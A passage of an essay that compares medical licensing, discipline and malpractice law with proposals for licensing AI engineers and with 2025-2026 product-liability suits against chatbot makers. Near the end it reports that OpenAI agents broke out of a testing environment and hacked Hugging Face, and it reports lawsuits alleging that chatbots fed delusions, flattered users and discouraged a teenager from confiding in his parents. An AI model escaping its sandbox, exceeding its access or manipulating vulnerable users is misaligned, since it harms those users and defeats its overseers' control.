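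Meta's Oversight Board, which began taking cases in 2020, shows that a technology company can supply some of what is missing. It hears appeals about particular posts, and the people who appeal can submit statements. Its rulings on those posts bind the company. Meta funds the board through a separate trust, which makes it harder to close than an internal team. However, the board reviews content decisions after Meta has made them, and its wider policy recommendations are only advisory.

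OpenAI's Expert Council on Well-Being and AI is closer to the older pattern. In October 2025, the company announced that eight outside specialists would advise it on healthy interactions with its products, and said that it remained responsible for its own decisions. OpenAI did not announce any way for a user, parent or employee to bring a case to the council, whereas a nurse can call a hospital's ethics service about a single patient.

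## Medical licensing and the absence of a licence for AI developers

Every American state requires doctors to hold a licence, and a state board can take it away. The clinical ethicists who advise doctors can work without one. No state appears to require the people who train AI models to hold a licence.

Medical licensing is much older than principlism. Most US states had a licensing law by 1900, and the Supreme Court upheld West Virginia's in 1889, 90 years before Beauchamp and Childress published *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. The four principles therefore cannot be the reason licensing boards exist, although they may have influenced what the boards punish.

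### From medical school to a disciplinary hearing

A future doctor normally earns a medical degree, passes a national examination in several parts and then treats patients under supervision. California requires three years of this postgraduate training. The state board checks these qualifications, issues the licence and collects a fee whenever the doctor renews it.

Anyone from a patient to a government agency can complain to the board about a doctor. According to the Federation of State Medical Boards' *About Physician Discipline*, the board can then investigate, hold a formal hearing and impose a penalty. The doctor has a right to due process, but the board can suspend the licence at once if patients are in immediate danger. Penalties range from a reprimand or a compulsory course to probation, limits on practice and revocation. If a disciplined doctor holds licences in other states, the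 Federation alerts those states within 24 hours, which makes it harder to escape a disciplinary record by moving. Some boards also open an investigation when a doctor's malpractice settlements reach a certain number.

Medical licensing enforces ethical duties mainly through each state's medical practice act, which defines unprofessional conduct. The Federation's examples include sexual misconduct, fraud, neglect of a patient, excessive prescribing and care below the accepted standard. Ohio's statute also lets the board discipline a doctor for breaking the American Medical Association's code of ethics, so a doctor there can lose their licence for breaking a rule written by a private association.

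These offences cover the four principles unevenly. Most involve harm to patients or dishonesty, and none of the Federation's examples concerns justice. A board is therefore unlikely to discipline a competent, honest doctor for treating only wealthy patients.

### How often boards use their powers

The Medical Board of California oversees about 155,000 doctors, more than any other medical board. Its *Annual Report 2024-2025* (2025) shows that few complaints end in a penalty.

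| July 2024 to June 2025 | Number |
|---|---|
| Complaints received | 9,707 |
| Complaints sent for investigation | 1,012 |
| Cases referred to the attorney general | 445 |
| Actions against doctors and applicants | 364 |
| Of these, licences surrendered | 88 |
| Of these, licences revoked | 38 |

Many of the actions arose from complaints made in earlier years. Many complaints could never have led to a penalty, because the board had no jurisdiction or the complainant stopped responding. Still, some outcomes look lenient. Of the 21 actions for sexual misconduct, 11 ended in probation or a public reprimand, and the other 10 ended with the doctor losing or surrendering the licence.

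The best-known national count comes from Oshel and Steinbrook's *Ranking of the Rate of State Medical Boards' Serious Disciplinary Actions, 2021-2023*, published by the consumer group Public Citizen. They counted only actions that clearly affected a doctor's ability to practise, such as revocations and suspensions, and left out probation. Boards took 1,196 such actions in 2023, down from 1,493 in 2019. From 2021 to 2023, the national average was 0.81 per 1,000 doctors a year.

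Ohio's rate was 1.82, almost eleven times the 0.17 in neighbouring Indiana. Oshel and Steinbrook see no reason to think that Ohio's doctors are that much worse, so they attribute the difference to the boards. In The Hospitalist, Oshel blamed similar gaps in an earlier ranking on uneven enforcement, small budgets and the dominance of doctors on the boards.

This is probably mostly right, but the ranking also depends on what boards report to a federal database. The database shows no serious actions by Pennsylvania's main medical board in 2023, while the Pennsylvania Department of State lists five revocations and 17 suspensions by the same board that year. Some of these may have involved other professions that the board licenses, but probably not all of them did. McIntosh, Oetterer and DuBois (2026), in *Empowering Change*, also caution that people disagree about whether the variation points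 to failing boards.

Even Ohio's rate is low compared with the amount of harm in hospitals. Oshel and Steinbrook cite a government study which estimated that 59,000 Medicare patients suffered preventable harm in hospital in one month of 2008. Much of that harm comes from poor systems rather than from doctors who should lose their licences. Nobody has established how many doctors a good board would discipline, so a low rate could mean that most doctors behave well or that boards miss most of those who don't.

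### Warning signs in medical school

A profession that controls its own training can look for warning signs in students before they get a licence. Papadakis, Teherani and colleagues (2005), in *Disciplinary Action by Medical Boards and Prior Behavior in Medical School*, tested whether such signs exist. They compared the student files of 235 graduates of three medical schools, whom 40 state boards had disciplined between 1990 and 2003, with those of 469 matched graduates of the same schools and years who had no such record.

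About 39% of the disciplined doctors had behaved unprofessionally as students, compared with 19% of the others. After adjustment for other differences, the odds of later discipline were three times as high for students with such a record. Unprofessional behaviour was more strongly linked to later discipline than poor grades or low admission test scores were. California Healthline's *Disciplinary Actions Against Physicians Linked With Unprofessional Behaviors in Medical School* reports that the odds were 8.5 times as high for students who had been irresponsible at least three times, for example by missing clinics or not following up on patients. That estimate rests on very few students, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 1.8 to 40.1.

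In *Medical student behavior a sign of things to come*, Papadakis warned that a retrospective study cannot predict how current students will behave. Serious discipline is so rare that even a student with three times the usual odds will most likely never face it. If a school expelled every student with a bad mark for conduct, most of those expelled would have become acceptable doctors, and the school would still miss most of those whom medical boards later discipline.

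The study also used discipline as its measure of bad practice, and discipline often has little to do with medical skill. American Medical News (2006) lists drug or alcohol use as the leading violation among the 235 doctors, at 15%, and negligence at 6%. Negligence and incompetence account for 37% of actions in California's latest figures, so the mix may have changed since then or may vary by state. The finding is useful for AI because it shows that conduct in training gives some indication of conduct in practice. Nobody collects information about AI developers' conduct in training, and many of them learned their trade on the job or in another field.

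### Slow boards and protected doctors

In California, investigations of doctors by the state's sworn officers took an average of 542 days in 2024–25. Adding the average times for the other stages brings the total to more than three years. A doctor can usually keep seeing patients during that time, although California issued 56 orders that suspended or restricted licences before a final decision.

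Critics also object that boards look after their own profession. Doctors hold eight of the 15 seats on California's board, and doctors' renewal fees supply most of its money. Practising dentists controlled North Carolina's dental board, which had told non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled against the board, holding that a board run by members of the profession it regulates can face antitrust claims unless the state actively supervises it. Licensing can also keep qualified people out, which makes care scarcer and more expensive.

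Defenders of medical licensing reply that doctors need a licence to earn a living, so a fair hearing has to take time, and that laypeople cannot easily judge a surgeon's technique. During oral argument in the dental case, one justice suggested that a state might reasonably want brain surgeons to decide who may practise brain surgery. Even harsh critics of licensing, who direct most of their criticism at licences for work such as hair braiding, tend to accept it where customers cannot judge quality and mistakes are dangerous.

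The defence justifies having boards better than it justifies how they operate. McIntosh and colleagues surveyed board members and staff, and 64% agreed that boards needed to improve how they investigate and judge serious wrongdoing. The researchers then ran a workshop on how to adopt some of 56 recommended policies. Five months later, only five of the 19 people who answered a follow-up survey reported that their board had adopted any.

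Doctors also report one another less often than the idea of a self-policing profession implies. Of California's 9,707 complaints, only 109 came from other licensees or professional societies, although doctors may have made some of the anonymous complaints. The profession writes the standards and judges the cases, but it relies largely on patients to report possible violations.

### Why programmers never needed a licence

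Texas tried to make software engineering a licensed profession in 1998, when its engineering board recognised it as a separate discipline. Engineers who designed software for the public could then get the same kind of licence as those who designed bridges, but Texas did not require everyone who wrote code to have one.

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) opposed licensing the following year. It argued that the field did not yet know enough about building reliable software, so a licence would assure the public of a competence that nobody could test. The IEEE Computer Society, its counterpart among engineers, was more sympathetic to licensing and continued to work on defining what a software engineer should know.

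The national council that sets American engineering examinations introduced one for software in 2013. Only 81 people took it in its first five sittings. The council announced in 2018 that it would drop the examination and held it for the last time in April 2019.

The low numbers do not prove the ACM's view of the state of the field, though that view may have been correct. Most states exempt engineers who work on their employer's products from licensing, and that covers nearly everyone at a software company. Passing the examination gave programmers a title that few employers asked for, and they could do the same work for the same pay without it. Few people would take medical licensing examinations either if hospitals could hire doctors who had not passed them.

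### Codes without penalties

The computing associations had codes of ethics instead, with expulsion as the strongest penalty.

The 2018 experiment by McNamara and colleagues, which Mittelstadt cites as evidence that codes of ethics do little, tested only the effect of a single reading of the ACM code. The researchers told some participants to consider the code while answering 11 short, hypothetical dilemmas with nothing at stake. They found no measurable effect, but this is little evidence about a code that people study for years and that their employers take seriously.

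The evidence that enforcement is what makes a code effective comes from a 2010 meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart and colleagues, which drew on more than 30 years of workplace research. It fits the idea that principles need institutions, but most of the underlying evidence is correlational. A company that enforces its code may also hire more carefully or have more honest managers, so enforcement may not explain the whole effect.

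The two studies give good reason to doubt that publishing another code would change how AI developers behave. They give weaker reason to expect that a licence would, because neither study compares licensed with unlicensed professions.

### Sharma's licence for AI engineers

The fullest proposal for such a licence is *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025) by Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University. Sharma thinks that regulators lack the expertise to control how AI systems are designed, and that lawsuits come too late and usually fail, so the proposal focuses on individual engineers.

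Under Sharma's proposal, anyone who builds AI products for sale would need a licence. Academic researchers and contributors to open-source projects would not, just as a scientist who studies a new treatment in a laboratory is not practising medicine. A new federal board would decide which tasks require a licence. Sharma is confident that training a model should, but leaves open whether gathering the data or testing the model should too. The board could create several grades of licence, as medicine has for doctors and nurse practitioners. AI degrees would have to include safety and ethics.

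The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards. Sharma's model for these standards is the American psychiatric manual of mental disorders, one edition of which took thousands of experts six years to produce. Laypeople would sit on the board alongside engineers, and Sharma suggests equal numbers of practising and non-practising members.

Under Sharma's proposal, colleagues and members of the public could report an engineer to a disciplinary tribunal, which could impose penalties ranging from a fine to loss of the licence. Because medical boards are short of money and reluctant to punish, Sharma would give the new board a generous budget and publish more about its cases. Enforcement could also go to a separate agency such as the Federal Trade Commission. This separation would probably matter, because California's 109 complaints from fellow professionals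 suggest that doctors seldom report one another, and engineers at the same company have even more reason to keep quiet.

The security expert Bruce Schneier, responding to an earlier draft in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024), wrote that he could see the appeal of licensing but that it had never seemed feasible to him.

### Who answers for a model that hundreds of people built

It is usually clear who made a surgical error, but less clear who is responsible for a fault in a frontier model that hundreds of people may have worked on. Sharma responds with the example of two walkways that collapsed in a Kansas City hotel in 1981, killing 114 people. The engineer in charge argued that others were responsible for the part that failed. A committee of the American Society of Civil Engineers decided that whoever puts their seal on the final design is responsible for all of it. Missouri later revoked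 the licences of two of the engineers. Sharma wants the person who gives final approval to an AI product to be similarly responsible for everything from the choice of data to the safety tests.

This solves the legal problem better than the technical one. Before a hotel opens, an engineer can calculate whether a steel rod will hold a walkway, but the person who approves a model cannot work out its behaviour from the design and has to rely on tests that may miss something. Haupt makes a related point in *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, arguing that when AI gives medical or legal advice, it makes less sense to discipline the programmer the more a lapse results from machine learning rather than a programmer's decision.

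A tribunal could still ask whether the engineer ran the expected tests, read the results and acted on them. Similarly, when a patient dies after reasonable treatment, medical boards are supposed to judge the doctor's conduct, not the outcome. An engineer who approved a model despite a clear warning would have a case to answer even if nobody could have predicted the exact harm.

Automated coding makes it harder to say who built a system. If software agents write most of the code, a rule that only licensed people may write it would be either unenforceable or ruinous. The threat of a tribunal would not change an agent's behaviour, because the agent has no livelihood to lose. It would still be possible to license the person who approves the work, since doctors already answer for tasks they delegate. But one person may not be able to meaningfully review what thousands of agents produce. Haupt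 notes that a licensed professional who does not understand the technology is unqualified to supervise it. An exhausted engineer who approves code without reading it would not be a much better supervisor.

### Refusing an employer

A licence could help engineers most in their dealings with employers. Sharma points out that a hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. An engineer who risked losing a licence could refuse an unsafe order on the same grounds.

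An AI company that dismisses an ethicist today can carry on without one. If the law required a licensed engineer to approve a system before release, a company that dismissed an engineer for refusing would have to find another who was willing to take the risk of approving it. The engineer's refusal would be much closer to a veto than any power AI companies now give their ethicists.

But the company could look for an engineer who honestly disagreed with the first. Sharma would not punish engineers for holding a minority view that has responsible support, which seems fair in a young field. Experts in the field disagree widely about the dangers, so a company could probably find someone respectable to approve almost anything. The proposal also penalizes the engineer when an executive may have set the deadline. Licensing the executives who make release decisions would address that, though Sharma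 concentrates on engineers.

### Standards, open models and foreign developers

The ACM's old objection to licensing, that nobody can test for a competence the field has not defined, still has some force. Sharma replies that medicine was in a far worse state when it began licensing. In the mid-1800s, perhaps half of Harvard's medical students could not write, and surgeons operated with instruments they had dropped on the floor. Licensing, together with longer courses and stricter schools, then raised standards. On this view, a profession can begin licensing before its standards are perfect, because licensing can start by forbidding the worst practices.

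The history partly supports Sharma. It shows that licensing can come before settled knowledge, but the improvement took decades. A reader of Schneier's post objected that licensing suits fields that change slowly, because in other fields the examination tests skills people no longer use. Six years of drafting would be far too long for a standard on frontier models. A board could partly avoid these problems by testing skills that change less, such as designing a fair evaluation or knowing when to stop a training run and report a problem.

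Other readers asked how a licence could restrain people abroad, or anyone who downloads a model and changes it. A country can at least control what companies sell there. A doctor who trained in France needs a state licence to treat patients in Texas, and the United States could require a licensed engineer to approve any AI product sold to Americans, wherever its developer is based. This would not stop anyone from using a model they had downloaded from a foreign website.

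Sharma's exemptions for open-source work and research create further problems. If contributors to open-source projects need no licence, a company might escape the rules by giving its model away. Yet Sharma also imagines the profession forbidding its members to release highly capable models openly, so that Meta could not order its engineers to do so. These positions are consistent only if the board treats a company's free release as commercial work. A developer could also avoid the licence by calling almost any training run research. The two OpenAI incidents of 2026, in which models got past their restrictions, happened during testing and training. A licence that applied only to finished products would miss such dangers, as would a review held only before release.

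### Bills and certificates in 2025 and 2026

No American bill from 2025 or 2026 appears to have proposed a licence for individual AI engineers. Congress has considered controls on the product instead. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. It does not appear to have become law. Under the bill, a company could lose access to the market, but its engineers would not risk being barred from the profession.

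Voluntary certificates have appeared too. In 2025 ISACA, an association for people who audit and secure computer systems, introduced one for auditing AI and another for managing its security. Both are for people who already hold a related qualification, and neither is meant for people who train frontier models. An employer may value such a certificate, but a developer can build and sell a model without employing anyone who has one.

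A California law that took effect in January 2026 allows the state's health licensing boards to act against a company whose AI system falsely implies that it holds a licence to practise. The medical board can therefore pursue a developer whose chatbot claims to be a doctor, although the people who built the chatbot need no licence to do so.

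## Malpractice law and liability for harm from AI

A state medical board can end a doctor's career, but it does not compensate the patient. To get compensation, an injured American usually has to sue for malpractice, meaning negligence by a professional. Judges developed most of this law case by case and were enforcing parts of it decades before Beauchamp and Childress wrote their book. People who blame an AI system for an injury can sue its developer too, but they have to rely on other branches of the law, and few of their cases have progressed far in court.

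### What a patient has to prove

Suppose a radiologist overlooks a tumour on a scan and the patient later dies. To win compensation, the family has to prove that the radiologist owed the patient a duty of care, which follows from agreeing to read the scan; that the radiologist breached that duty by falling below the standard of care; that the breach caused the death; and that the family suffered losses the law compensates. If the cancer was already incurable at the time of the scan, the family may be unable to prove causation and get nothing, however careless the radiologist was.

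The standard of care works differently in medicine than in most other fields. In ordinary negligence cases, a jury can decide that a whole industry is careless. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court thought they should have.

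Juries in malpractice cases may traditionally decide only whether the doctor departed from the profession's customary practice, not whether that custom is reasonable (Choi, 2024, *AI Malpractice*). The patient normally needs an expert witness to establish what the custom is. Many states won't hear a claim without a certificate of merit from a member of the profession. A doctor can also defend a treatment that most colleagues reject, if a recognised minority accepts it.

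Choi points out that this standard can be higher or lower than reasonable care, since doctors may demand more or less of one another than a jury would. Some courts have refused to defer to the profession's customs. In 1974 Washington's supreme court found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a young woman a simple glaucoma test, even though experts agreed that the profession did not routinely test people under 40. Legal scholars have since described a gradual shift towards reasonable care. Still, medicine has customs that a court can consult, most of which doctors established.

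### How courts came to require consent

Mary Schloendorff agreed to let doctors at New York Hospital examine a lump while she was under ether but, by her account, told them not to operate. A surgeon removed the tumour anyway. She developed gangrene and lost several fingers. In 1914 Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that adults of sound mind have a right to determine what happens to their bodies, and that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. Schloendorff still lost her case, because the court held that a charitable hospital was not liable for what its doctors did.

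Cardozo's rule required doctors to get consent but not to explain anything. In 1957 a California appeals court heard the case of Martin Salgo, whose legs were paralysed after doctors injected dye into his aorta for a test. The court said doctors must disclose the facts a patient needs to give "informed consent", a phrase that American judges had apparently not used before. But it gave doctors discretion over how much to tell a frightened patient.

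Three years later, the Kansas Supreme Court ruled for Irma Natanson, who had suffered severe burns from radiation treatment after breast cancer surgery. It held that her doctor had to explain the risks, but only as fully as a reasonable doctor would have. Professional custom therefore still determined how much doctors had to tell patients.

In *Canterbury v. Spence* (1972), a federal appeals court in Washington, DC, held that doctors must disclose the risks a reasonable patient would consider significant, whether or not other doctors usually mention them. Jerry Canterbury, a 19-year-old clerk with back pain, had spinal surgery without being told that it carried a risk of paralysis, which his surgeon put at about 1%. He fell from his hospital bed the next day and was left partly paralysed. To win, he also had to show that a reasonable person who knew of the risk would have refused the operation.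 At the retrial, the jury found for the surgeon and the hospital. Roughly half the states now use a version of the court's test, and the others still require doctors to disclose what a reasonable doctor would.

American courts were therefore enforcing a form of respect for autonomy 65 years before principlism appeared in print, and the ruling that stopped doctors from setting the standard came seven years before principlism did. Wolf (1994) reports in *Shifting Paradigms in Bioethics and Health Law* that scholars disagree about which field led the other. George Annas has argued that health law drives bioethics, while Alexander Capron and Vicki Michel reply that bioethics has also shaped the law. The order of events supports Annas's view, at least on consent.

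However, these rulings may have done little for patients. Jay Katz, the law professor who had criticised Congress's response to Tuskegee, called the law of informed consent "substantially mythic and fairy tale-like" as a means of advancing patients' right to decide. A patient can generally win only if the undisclosed risk causes an injury. A doctor who conceals an operation's dangers owes nothing if it goes well, even though the patient was denied a choice.

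### Negligence without claims and claims without negligence

Most victims of medical negligence never sue. The Harvard Medical Practice Study reviewed about 30,000 records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. Its reviewers found that medical care had injured 3.7% of patients and that negligence accounted for just over a quarter of these injuries. In a 1991 paper, Localio and colleagues matched the records with malpractice claims and found that eight of the 280 patients injured by negligence had filed a claim. After adjusting for how they had drawn the sample, they estimated that about 1.5% of such patients in the whole state had filed one.

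Many of those who did sue had weak cases. In 1996 Brennan and colleagues reported how 46 of the claims from the same study had ended. Patients received money in five of the nine cases in which the reviewers had found a negligent injury, and in ten of the 24 in which they thought medical care had not injured anyone. The severity of the patient's disability predicted payment better than whether the doctor had been negligent.

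Nine cases are too few to support a firm conclusion, and a larger study found better results for the malpractice system. Studdert and colleagues (2006) had doctors review 1,452 closed claims from five liability insurers. The reviewers judged that 37% of the claims involved no error. Patients received payment in 73% of the claims in which an error had caused an injury, compared with 28% of those with an injury but no error. But the process was slow and expensive. The average claim took five years from the injury to its conclusion, and legal fees and other administrative costs came to 54 cents for every dollar of compensation.

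These findings are compatible. Lawyers and insurers seem to judge claims fairly well once they are made, although they make many mistakes. The larger failure occurs before a claim is made. Patients may not know that an error occurred, and lawyers who work for a share of the award have little reason to accept a small case.

Malpractice law is also supposed to make doctors more careful. Mello and colleagues (2020) reviewed 37 studies of whether it does. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside obstetrics, 15 found no association with the risk of liability, and the other five found only limited evidence of one. None of the seven studies of readmissions and avoidable hospital stays found an association. In obstetrics, nine of 16 studies found no significant association with outcomes such as birth injuries. Mello and colleagues concluded that greater liability, at least in its current form, was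 not associated with better care.

I find this convincing as evidence about more or less liability, but it does not show what would happen with none. The studies mostly compare times and places where suing was easier or harder, for instance because a state had capped damages, but every state still lets patients sue. Liability may also have weak effects in medicine for reasons that may not apply to a software company. Insurance pays nearly all the damages, and a doctor may face only one or two claims in a career, so doctors have little opportunity to learn from them. An AI developer could face hundreds of claims about one model and respond to all of them by changing it.

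### Why AI suits are about products

In 2026 a Florida pastor sued OpenAI over medical advice from ChatGPT. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, he alleges that the chatbot gave him dangerous and inaccurate advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, and that he delayed getting care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. A doctor who gave a patient the same advice could expect a malpractice suit. But nobody at OpenAI had agreed to treat him, and the law does not generally regard people who build AI models as members of a profession.

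Plaintiffs have therefore turned to older general-purpose rules. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) lists strict product liability, negligence and wrongful death among their main legal theories. To prove negligence, plaintiffs must show that the developer was careless, for example by releasing a model without enough testing. Strict product liability does not require carelessness, but they must show that the product was defective or lacked an adequate warning.

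*Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* notes that American courts have two main tests for a defective design. Under one, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the other, courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness. Neither test depends on a profession's customs, so plaintiffs don't need to persuade an AI developer to testify about how good AI developers behave.

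OpenAI disputes that these rules apply. In October 2026 it argued in three suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not a product, according to *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026). A federal appeals court decision gives the argument some support. Two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms, and they sued the publisher. The court rejected their claims, largely because it feared that liability would discourage people from publishing ideas. FIRE, a free-speech group, warns in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that developers who face broad liability will stop their models from answering useful questions about health, chemicals or home repairs. FIRE acknowledges, though, that a chatbot, unlike an encyclopedia, can also be a companion or an agent that takes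 actions.

Plaintiffs try to avoid this problem by suing over a chatbot's design rather than its content. Lawyers who asked a California court to combine several suits against OpenAI listed features they said fostered dependency: a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, a tendency to flatter and agree, and constant availability. This approach has had some success against social media companies. In June 2026 a California judge upheld a jury's verdict against Meta and YouTube for harm to a child. According to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*, the judge found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed the plaintiff, regardless of the content she saw there. Meta said it expected an appeals court to overturn the ruling. Design is also harder to separate from content in a chatbot, because its agreeable manner consists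 of the words it produces.

### Garcia and Raine

The first prominent test was *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, an app that lets people talk to invented personalities. She sued the company, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida in October 2024. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of her claims to proceed. The judge treated the app as a product where the claims concerned its design rather than the ideas it expressed, and said she was not prepared at that stage to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

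In January 2026, before the case reached a jury, Character.AI and Google agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. As AI Productivity observes, a settlement sets no precedent. Conway's decision remains useful to other plaintiffs, but it was an early ruling by one trial judge, and other courts don't have to follow it.

Adam Raine, who was 16, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that ChatGPT had discussed suicide methods with him and discouraged him from confiding in them. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that he had broken its terms of use, that he had been at risk before he used ChatGPT, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, is still pending.

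On 3 February 2026 a judge combined the Raines' suit with 11 others for joint management, although the Raines opposed this. The order, San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), also suspended the cases until a trial judge took over. The group has kept growing, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that four more people had sued in October and that their lawyers expected the new cases to join it. No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable for Adam Raine's death.

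Other cases are at an equally early stage. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself after ChatGPT allegedly fed his delusions. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports that in April 2026 a federal judge decided only that his estate's suit could continue alongside one on behalf of his mother's estate. FIRE cites a tracker that lists nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, so courts will probably give firmer answers within a few years.

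### Causation, custom and contracts

A family in a case like the Raines' has to prove that the person would probably have lived if the chatbot had behaved differently. That is hard to prove when the person was already in distress, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's suicide. Violence against other people adds a further step. In the Florida State cases, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the shooting (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

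Chatbots usually leave a complete transcript, which gives plaintiffs an advantage over a patient's family, who rarely have a word-for-word record of what the doctor said. Since January 2026, California has also barred developers from using the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously, but plaintiffs still have to prove that the system caused the harm.

AI development also lacks settled customs. In a malpractice suit against a radiologist, both sides can find witnesses who know how a competent radiologist reads a scan. There is much less agreement on how many tests a careful developer runs before release, or how often a chatbot may fail them. A jury can still decide what was reasonable, as the court did with the tugboats, but it has less evidence to guide it. The safety frameworks that California and New York require may help, because a plaintiff could show that a developer broke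 its own published rules.

State officials have found a more direct way to rely on a company's promises. On 14 October 2026, eight attorneys general filed separate suits against OpenAI. Bernard and Hendrix report that the attorneys general mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. To prove deception, a state has to show that OpenAI's product was less safe than OpenAI said, but it does not have to establish what a careful developer would have done. However, a developer could avoid this kind of liability by promising less.

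Contracts can make it harder to recover damages from an AI company than from a doctor or hospital. In 1963 California's supreme court refused to enforce a form in which a hospital's patients gave up their right to sue for negligence, and Choi notes that professionals generally cannot escape malpractice claims by contract. AI companies ask users to accept terms of service, and OpenAI's have limited its liability to $100 or what the customer paid over the previous year, whichever is greater. Courts may decline to enforce such a limit after a death or against a child, and it doesn't bind people who never accepted the terms, such as Soelberg's mother. But it gives the company another argument, and many people with smaller losses will see no point in suing.

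### New rules in Europe and stalled bills in Washington

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive addresses several of these obstacles for products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The developer is liable for a defect without proof of carelessness, and cannot exclude that liability by contract. A court can order the developer to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the court may presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the harm, once the injured person shows that this is likely. The developer can then try to prove otherwise.

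The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so someone who loses a job because of a biased system would have to claim under another law. It also excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to help people who have to prove fault. It would have let courts presume in some circumstances that a company's breach of duty had caused an AI system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Each country's own law therefore still governs claims that depend on carelessness.

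In the United States, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would define AI systems as products, let people sue developers in federal court for defective designs and inadequate warnings, and restrict contract terms that waive those rights. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would instead protect developers from suits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use, provided the developers published certain information about their models. Neither bill appears to have become law, and both will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

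The RISE Act would leave the doctor liable for a mistake that the doctor and the AI system made together. That makes sense if the doctor can check the system's advice, but less sense if the system diagnoses better than the doctor does. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* raises the question of what happens to the standard of care once AI outperforms doctors. A doctor who ignored the system's advice might then be negligent.

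### Three standards for AI work

Choi, a professor of law and computer science at Ohio State University, asks whether courts should judge AI developers themselves by the malpractice standard. He does not think licences, degrees or codes of ethics decide the matter, since courts began deferring to medical custom when doctors were poorly educated and quarrelled among themselves. In his account, an occupation needs the malpractice standard when its work requires judgement because the science is uncertain, bad outcomes are unavoidable even for competent people, and society cannot do without the service. Without that standard, juries would tend to blame a surgeon for every death, and people might stop becoming surgeons.

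He thinks AI work easily meets the second condition, because a model only approximates the world and some of its errors will hurt people. It is less clear whether AI work meets the first. Developers choose a learning method, its settings and the training data partly by trial and error, and often cannot explain why a choice works. But the range of choices is fairly narrow, and developers can measure a model's errors more easily than those of ordinary software, so experts may come to agree on good practice. In 2024 he doubted that AI met the third condition, since most people could manage without it.

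Choi compares AI to early aviation. In 1938 an influential summary of American law classed flying as an "ultrahazardous" activity, partly because aeroplanes were hard to control and because air travel was neither common nor essential. Anyone who flew one had to pay for the damage it did on the ground, however careful they had been. This strict liability eased as flying became safer and more common, and Choi expects AI to follow a similar path.

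| Standard | What the injured person must show | When Choi would apply it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The AI system caused the harm | While AI is not essential to society |
| Malpractice | The developer departed from accepted professional practice | Once AI is part of ordinary life, for work on which experts disagree |
| Ordinary care | The developer was careless | Once AI is part of ordinary life, for work on which experts agree |

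The strict liability in his aviation example is tougher on defendants than the product liability in the chatbot suits, because the injured person would not need to prove a defect.

In their 2025 petition, the lawyers suing OpenAI cited the company's claim that ChatGPT had more than 700 million weekly users. AI is common by that measure, though it is debatable whether it is essential. If it has become essential, then by his reasoning strict liability should begin to give way, and work on which experts disagree should come under the malpractice standard. Developers would then get some deference just as the first serious injury cases approach trial, before they have developed many customs for courts to defer to.

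But he also gives a good reason to withhold it. Malpractice law lets a profession largely govern itself. Several of the most prominent people in AI have warned that the technology could threaten humanity's existence, and courts might reasonably hesitate to let an occupation govern itself when its own leaders doubt that it can. Courts could also treat the two parts of the business separately, since a hospital's diagnostic tool may be close to essential, while an attempt to build a much more capable model is, for now, an experiment that society could do without.

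### Harm too large to compensate

All these standards assume that somebody can pay for the harm afterwards. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned, in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission on 10 November 2026, that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the entire insurance industry could underwrite. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so once the possible damage exceeds that amount, the prospect of a lawsuit gives the company no further reason to be careful. There may also be no lawsuit if the victims are dead or the courts no longer function.

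The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed a partial remedy in 2024. When an AI system causes modest harm but could have caused far worse, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger danger. One candidate is the July 2026 incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke out of a testing environment and hacked into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Athrappully notes that OpenAI itself called this a "warning shot". Hugging Face would have an easier case than most plaintiffs because it could identify the intruder and add up its losses. But Weil's approach works only if a small accident happens before a large one and judges are willing to punish a company for harm that did not occur.

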